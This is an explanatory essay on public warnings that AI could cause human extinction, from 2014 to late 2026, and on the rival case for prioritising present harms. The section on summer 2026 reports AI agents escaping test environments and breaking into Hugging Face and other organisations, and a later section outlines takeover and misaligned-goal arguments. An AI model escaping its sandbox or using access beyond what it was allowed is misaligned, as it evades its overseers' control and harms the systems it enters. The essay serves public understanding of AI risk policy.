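# Warnings that AI threatens humanity: how they are received and how they compare with near-term harms

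## Who has warned that AI could end humanity, and when

Since 2014, a growing number of scientists, company leaders and researchers have issued extinction warnings, which are public statements that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a catastrophe on that scale. The best-known early warnings came from famous people outside the field. By 2026, warnings were coming from staff and chief executives at the companies that build the most capable systems. Critics have objected for nearly as long that the warnings distract from harms AI is already causing. The two camps disagree about which concern should get attention, research money and laws.

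An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. In the usual example with AI, a company builds a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and it pursues goals its makers never intended and nobody can stop it. The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

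Near-term harms are those that AI already causes or that people expect it to cause soon, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and harm to children. In January 2020, for instance, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, because face-recognition software had wrongly matched his photograph to an image from a shop's security camera.

The study of public opinion also uses the terms framing and salience. Framing is choosing which aspect of an issue to emphasize. For example, a journalist can present the same new AI model as a step towards extinction or as a threat to office jobs. Salience is how highly people rank an issue among the problems they care about. It is separate from belief, because a voter may think AI could well end humanity and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

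### From Hawking to a proposed ban, 2014 to 2025

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat people faced, and that he leaned towards some regulatory oversight of it. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Both remarks made headlines around the world, mostly because of who made them. In January 2015 the two men joined many AI researchers in signing a milder open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signers wanted more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for it.

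The next wave of warnings followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the same institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and calling on governments to force a pause if the companies would not stop. Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, and the list eventually passed 30,000 names. No leading developer announced a pause. The signers' listed worries included propaganda and job losses as well as losing control of civilisation, so this letter at least covered both near-term harms and existential risk.

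Two months later, at the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning that focused on extinction. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak freely about the risk. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Hinton's odds of an AI-driven catastrophe as 10% to 20%. The statement did not call for a pause, a law or any other specific measure, which probably helped rival chief executives agree on it.

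A year later, the warnings began to take the form of resignations. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in May 2024 amid disputes over how much to prioritize safety. Jan Leike left the same month, writing on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, by Lichtenberg's figures, but much of the public took the departures for an internal company matter that followed from the board's brief removal of chief executive Sam Altman the previous November.

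In autumn 2025 the requests became much larger. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so governments should agree to halt the work worldwide. The book became a bestseller, and Soares has since made the case on podcasts, including Mills, Warner and colleagues' *The AI Doomers*. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. The chief executives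 who had signed the May 2023 statement did not sign this one.

### The summer of 2026

At the start of 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was still distancing himself from people who wanted to stop AI development. Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether it was mature enough to use it. But he told readers to avoid "doomerism", and complained that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In February Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that "the world is in peril" in a post that got about a million views.

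In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about a week later, covered in ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring.

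Before that summer, people who warned that AI could escape human control relied mostly on hypothetical scenarios. Afterwards they could cite agents that had entered real organisations' computers without permission, although the warning of extinction still depended on an argument about systems that did not yet exist.

Calls from inside the industry to slow AI development had started before the disclosures and now multiplied. Anthropic had spoken in early June of slowing or suspending development, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and in late July Altman said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. That month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They worried that AI would soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand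 or control the results. They wrote that each company and country faced too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, and *Pacing the Frontier* does not use the word "extinction". The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Amodei.

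### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. In seven posts he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

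That last sentence reports what Coxon's colleagues think, which he was well placed to know. It is weaker as a forecast, since his job was training models, not studying their dangers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes much the same distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), rejecting the prediction but valuing the thread for what it shows about thinking inside the two companies.

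Coxon's argument was also narrower than most headlines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies should not be making that decision by themselves.

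Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon proposed no legislation, named no project to shut down and produced no documents. The complaint about documents is fair. Coxon was vague about remedies, but his sixth post, which paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*, did raise the possibility of "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

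Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills everyone. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Press accounts tended to conflate the two men's dates. Coxon had written of the end of this decade, about 2030, while Hubinger's phrase most naturally means the next ten years. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it, and it made news because of his job. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

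No earlier warning had spread so widely so quickly. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. By 13 September, paddo noted, the first post alone had 169 million views, about 28 times Leike's total. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen. Coxon also gave television interviews. In *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), he told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from science fiction films. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

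Commentators offer several reasons why Coxon's post drew more attention than Leike's or Sharma's, which had said something similar. paddo credits the replies, because senior people agreed in public this time, whereas employers had met earlier departures with silence. Forlini points to the summer's incidents, which had given the public a tangible example. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, attributes the response to new fear rather than a new message. Lichtenberg adds that the public was already angry with the industry over data centres; in a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% worried about what they would do to electricity rates. He also cites the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a claim that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen with true claims as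 easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Hinton. With only one episode to go on, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

Company leaders spoke next. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and if left unchecked this could outrun people's ability to control the result. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He conceded that nobody had been hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but a more capable swarm of agents with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He had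 in mind hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, growing as AI became more powerful. That is far less severe than extinction, and soon enough that it could be considered a near-term harm.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
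- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

None of this meant halting training. Amodei also explained why he now favoured slowing down, an idea he thought "made little sense" in 2023. He argued that researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time, so they would have had little use for the extra time a pause gave them, whereas current models were worth studying.

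Altman and Musk, who by now had his own AI company, both said they agreed. Altman promised similar outside oversight and, as Garfinkle reported, said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed about the danger but differed on the remedy. Coxon was open to a temporary ban on new capabilities, while Amodei asked for slower progress that companies would largely manage themselves.

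On 17 September, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced six more instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended three days later, 69% of 1,277 American adults said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and argued against treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

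Marcus had replied to Coxon within two days that AI was already causing harms and that constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the law professor Ryan Calo made a similar objection in *Nature* in October 2016, less than two years after Hawking spoke to the BBC. They argued that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use.

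## The case for putting extinction risk first

People who put extinction risk first mostly accept that AI is already doing harm. They think extinction is a different kind of loss, because nobody gets to learn from it. Put as premises and a conclusion, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If AI caused human extinction, the loss would be total and irreversible.
2. The probability of that is not tiny.
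3. Precautions have to come before the event, because there is no afterwards.
4. So preventing it should be among the world's top priorities now, even though it may never happen.

Most technologies get safer because people learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators study the wreckage and engineers change the design. This only works if people survive and still control the technology. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If the loss of control did prove irreversible, trial and error would fail even if everyone survived.

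The size of the loss also makes small changes in its probability matter. Risk analysts often multiply a loss by its probability to get an expected loss. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive. Gowers is not a campaigner, and says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. His calculation leaves out people not yet born. Some advocates include them, which makes the expected loss vastly larger and much easier to dispute. *Democratising Risk*, a critique from within the study of existential risk, calls expected-value reasoning of this kind hard to justify under deep uncertainty.

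### Why they think the probability is not tiny

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most extreme case, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) outlines. They describe modern AI as grown rather than built because engineers run an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, instead of designing the system part by part, and because engineers cannot tell from those numbers how the system will behave in new situations.

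Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training shapes what a system does without determining its goals. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and those people developed a taste for sweetness. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI might likewise acquire goals that match its trainers' wishes only under training conditions. It could then harm people without hating them, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win a conflict with humanity, even if no one can predict how, just as a person can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves.

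Much of this argument is analogy. The AI company Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in the matter, complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains no "testable theory that can be falsified with data". The complaint is partly fair, because the sucralose example shows only that a training process can produce the wrong goals. The claim in the book's title is true only if that happens nearly every time.

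The case for putting extinction first needs much less than that, and Bengio claims much less. In 2023, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he broke the danger into four statements and invited readers to put their own probability on each:

- **A:** within ten years, a midsize company will be able to afford to build an AI that outperforms people at a vast array of tasks.
- **B:** given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
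- **C:** given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating them as independent. Someone who gives A and D even odds, and B and C a one-in-five chance each, gets 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.5, or 9%. These inputs are only illustrative, but a person can be fairly relaxed about every step and still end up with a worrying total. To get a tiny total, the reader has to be almost certain, for example, that nobody will build such a system or that the defences will hold.

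### Acting before the event

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio argues for starting early because laws, regulators and treaties take years and sometimes decades to set up, and nobody knows when AI will reach human level. If governments wait until they are sure, they will probably act too late. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the same point using the example of pandemics, which few people thought about before COVID-19. "It's not too early to put guardrails in place," he said in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

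Russell proposes a rule borrowed from nuclear power. As the columnist Tanit Koch describes it, developers should have to show that the risk of losing control of a system is below a set threshold before they release it. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if people accept a one-in-10-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That multiple fits an annual risk of about 0.1%, or about 10% over a century. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has estimated the risk at 10%, and Amodei has said 25%.

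The four parties agree much more about the danger than about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. Bengio wants heavy investment in safety research, backed by regulation and treaties. Russell wants proof of safety before release. The Center for AI Safety asks only that reducing extinction risk be a global priority, and says in its press release that it is also "crucial" to address the harms AI is already causing.

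### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) tries to base the argument on the general principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of AI doomsday. Price is not a neutral party, since he used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

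Price reaches this conclusion by comparing the mistake of heeding a false warning with the mistake of dismissing a true one. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an earlier version of the essay written with the historian Matthew Connelly, illustrates the difference with examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room tests many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending one heart-attack patient home is much worse than wasting a blood test. A criminal court leans the other way and lets some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Each institution sets its burden of proof to avoid the worse mistake.

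Acting on a false warning about AI would cost money and delay some benefits, while dismissing a true one could kill eight billion people. Price concludes that it is up to people who want to dismiss the risk, including experts, to ask how likely they are to be wrong and whether that chance is small enough for a loss of this size.

His example of a failure to do this is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor Thiokol, had warned managers about the seals six months before. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers at first agreed, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management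 said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price admits the parallel is loose. Boisjoly's team knew the part that failed, whereas AI researchers are warning about systems that nobody has built yet. Price also picked a case in which the warning was right. A fair test of the principle would also count false alarms, and the launches and inventions that people would have lost by heeding them.

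Price proposes holding AI to a stricter standard than NASA's, taken from commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, or some 36 million a year. If about three flights a year end in a serious accident, the rate is roughly one per 10 million. He offers this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species.

He does not compare this limit with an estimate of AI risk, but in a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That estimate is 500,000 times the limit of 1 in 10 million.

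The comparison is a bit unfair, since it sets a risk per flight against a risk that humanity runs once. Spread evenly over a century, 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year. If a year of AI development counts as one flight, that is still 5,000 times Price's limit. A person would have to be more than 99.99999% sure that AI will not cause extinction to get below that limit, and it is hard to see how anyone could be.

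A more serious problem is that the aviation standard ignores AI's possible benefits. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year. They find that the planner should go ahead only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. That limit is 28,000 times looser than the aviation standard, but a 5% risk would still be about 18 times too high. Other assumptions allow higher risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes a surprising result from his earlier work, that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates. An estimate of 5% is therefore enough to justify concern, but whether it is enough to justify stopping depends partly on how good the future with AI would be if humanity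 survived.

### Guesses as probabilities

These calculations all need a probability, and the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think nobody has one worth using. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the many past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the odds of a huge asteroid strike from physics and thousands of small impacts. For superintelligent AI, there is no comparable record or theory. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In one forecasting tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed professional forecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

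A good track record cannot settle who is right about extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart.

Price had already answered a version of this objection. He writes that the *Challenger* warning was not based on large statistical trials either, and that risk managers routinely use imprecise, contested figures drawn from expert judgement. They have to when a choice is unavoidable, because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right about that, although Thiokol's engineers were much better placed to judge the risk because they had examined seals from earlier flights. Bengio makes the more modest claim that expert estimates are a useful signal but not enough to drive policy by themselves.

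The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. Price wants a low bar for taking a risk seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor want a high bar for restricting what people do, since in their view a liberal state should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could consistently hold both views, and support research and monitoring while opposing a ban. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That too is a judgement about an unprecedented event, and it has no better statistical basis than the forecasts they reject.

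### Pascal's mugging

Another objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything. The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky himself named in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You don't believe it, so the stranger promises more. The stranger can always increase the promised reward faster than your doubt grows, so if you decide simply by multiplying the reward by its probability, you will eventually hand over the wallet. Likewise, anyone could stop an experiment by claiming that it might destroy the world, however flimsy the claim.

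In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben recalls that a German chemist sued the physics laboratory CERN in 2008 to keep it from switching on the Large Hadron Collider. The chemist feared that the machine would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

Price calls the objection reasonable but replies that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm, which a mugger does not have. He adds that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Bengio agrees that 5% is not "Pascal's wager territory", and adds that the argument doesn't need infinite losses, because many lesser catastrophes would be unacceptable too. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* draws the line where people's reasoning breaks down: they can reason about 1 in 100 and, with practice, 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a billion they mostly confuse themselves.

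These replies rely on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor call guesses, but the estimates seem good enough. Being unable to say whether a risk is 5% or 0.05% is quite different from having grounds to think it is one in a billion. CERN did have such grounds. Its physicists pointed out that for billions of years cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with more energy than the collider could produce, without destroying it. That argument met a very high burden of proof, and nobody has produced a comparable one about superintelligence.

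### How much a low bar can justify

Even if extinction from AI is a risk worth taking seriously, it still competes for money and attention with harms that are certain. Price's principle does not determine how much it should get, which depends on what the next dollar would achieve. If a police force stops using face-recognition software that leads to false arrests, it can count the false arrests it avoids, but nobody could observe the 0.1-point fall in Gowers's example.

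Jones has made the most careful attempt at an amount. He starts from the $10 million at which US agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head. To turn this into an annual budget, he multiplies three numbers:

- the effectiveness of spending, for which he uses 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level
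- the risk itself, for which he uses 1%
- the value of a remaining life, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year

The product is 0.018, or roughly 1.8% of GDP. Jones's fuller model gives 15.8% with his baseline assumptions, and averages above 8% across many simulations that vary those assumptions. These figures give no weight to future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

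The case is weakest on how effectively spending would reduce the risk. Jones offers 0.01 only as a plausible figure for effectiveness, and if the true number were a tenth of that, his rough answer would drop to 0.18%. When the risk is low and spending achieves little, his model recommends spending nothing. Growiec and Prettner assume that the spending works. They find that their planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year for a guarantee against catastrophe, even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but nobody can offer that guarantee.

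It is also unclear that the money should go to AI research. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observes that in many scenarios people are killed by an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon. If such a virus is possible, someone may eventually make it without AI. A person who took the danger seriously might therefore fund public health or disarmament. This works well for scenarios in which people misuse AI, but less well for an AI that pursues its own goals, since it might find a route that nobody had thought to block.

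*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a related argument in formal steps. Its premises are that AI can threaten humanity's existence only where there is human frailty, and that there are already good reasons to spend money on reducing that frailty. The argument concludes that takeover scenarios need little money of their own. This last step is doubtful, and the paper presents it as open to debate. More careful companies and better-run institutions would reduce many of AI's dangers, but they would not by themselves show how to give a superintelligence safe goals. Bengio's main reason for alarm is that nobody knows how to do that.

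## The case for putting near-term harms first

Some people who put near-term harms first regard extinction by AI as a fantasy. Others accept that it could happen but think it should be addressed later. Both groups want scientists, journalists and governments to deal first with the harm AI is already doing to people.

The best-known statement of this view is *Nature*'s editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", published in June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning. The editors concluded, as Price and Connelly quote them, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* summarises their two complaints. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate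 them. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

In March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) had replied to the pause letter in similar terms in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way. They named three: companies exploiting workers and taking data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and power being concentrated in a few hands. This criticism was a little harsh, because the letter did mention propaganda and job losses, though as possible future harms.

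Later that year, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), they wrote that wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography were AI's "real threat", and that its power to wipe out humanity was imaginary. They extended the argument to AI's enthusiasts in their book *The AI Con* (2025). According to Wink's *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”* (2026), they think people who expect abundance overestimate the technology, as do those who expect catastrophe.

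Many of these critics also hold the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to near-term harms. Surveys and experiments can test this claim. Even if it is false, the critics also argue that near-term harms are documented, that the victims are often people who were already badly off, that talk of all-powerful machines suits AI companies, and that solving today's problems prepares governments for later ones.

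### Documented harms and conjecture

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, called AI's present risks "real and here now". People can measure a harm they can observe and find out whether a remedy works, but they cannot do either with extinction.

The clearest figures concern sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender, and some images showed children under two (IWF, 2026). Some of the rise may come from more or better searching, and the true total is surely higher. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images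 have been turned into AI-abuse* also describes hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves and said the images had been faked or manipulated, and the harm to these children is clear without a court ruling.

Suicides after conversations with chatbots are harder to assess because their cause is disputed. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented companions, over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed, but the parties settled before trial. No court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a guide to the court filings, published on an app company's website.

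More cases are emerging. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News, 2026) reports a mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits and revenue troubles. Over the next two days, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) filed one of the private suits, over a 15-year-old's death. The suits are evidence that families and state officials blame the chatbots, but they don't establish how many of the dead would have lived without them.

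Evidence of biased decisions is even thinner in the best-known current case. WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. According to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026), he says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday must now face claims of this kind in California, but that only allows the case to continue. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit is better established because the police plainly had the wrong man.

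The harms described as "documented" range from images that analysts have counted to allegations that no court has tested. Even the allegations are easier to check than any p(doom) estimate, because a court can examine chat logs and hiring records.

In 2023, "conjecture" described nearly every step of the extinction scenario, but the word fits less well since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The eight states cite that incident in the same complaints that deal with suicide, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Losing control of AI on a small scale has therefore become a near-term harm, though it is still conjecture that this will lead to human extinction.

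Hanna and Bender's own reason for dismissing the scenario is less convincing now than when they gave it. In Scientific American they compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", toys that give vague answers when shaken, and denied that the models could reason. But the danger depends on what the models can do, such as breaking into a server, whether or not they understand anything.

A record of past harm is also the wrong test for extinction, because any risk of extinction, including one from nuclear war, would fail it until it was too late. People who put near-term harms first use forecasts too. Singh and Vale's *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* cites a prediction that, by the end of 2021, bots would be in use 35% of the time in the kind of call-centre work done in the Philippines, and warns that large parts of local populations will probably lose their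 income. The worry was reasonable, but the harm had not been documented.

A better reason to put extinction second is timing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The paper argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and gave the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change as examples. It added that if the company leaders who signed the statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once.

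This was a good challenge to a statement that gave no date. By September 2026 Coxon and Hubinger had given dates, but the companies kept their data centres running. The companies' stated fear of falling behind competitors may well be sincere, but a company that just wanted to carry on would give the same reason.

### Who bears the harm

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said of the pause letter that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Her point is partly about fairness. People who have the least have a strong claim to be helped first, and comfortable people who run a debate tend to overlook them. Gebru and colleagues think the people with a say should include immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output,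 and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting an ethical critique of AI with the power of the big companies, and looking for remedies with the communities that directly experience the harm.

Writers on the global South (roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) argue for putting near-term harms first by pointing to their effects on whole populations. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that police in Uganda credit facial recognition with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists fear for human rights under a government with a poor record. In Ethiopia, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war. According to the AI Now Institute, rural communities in India have lived with AI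 systems and their consequences for over a decade. After India hosted an international AI summit in 2026, a critique in The Wire contrasted companies' promises of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) with data centres that deplete water where it is already scarce.

Singh and Vale make the boldest argument, that military, economic and environmental risks from AI in the global South already match the imagined risks of superintelligence in magnitude and moral significance. They write that autonomous weapons built in rich countries kill people in poor ones, and that poor countries supply the minerals for AI hardware and take in the electronic waste. They think the superintelligence scenario gets more interest because it is "sexy", meaning sudden, easy to picture and flattering to human ingenuity.

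They may be right about what attracts attention, but they go too far in claiming that near-term harms are as great as the threat to humanity. Some of their evidence on weapons comes from studies of drone strikes as early as 2012, when people operated the drones by remote control. Near-term harms, however terrible, also leave survivors who can rebuild, sue or revolt.

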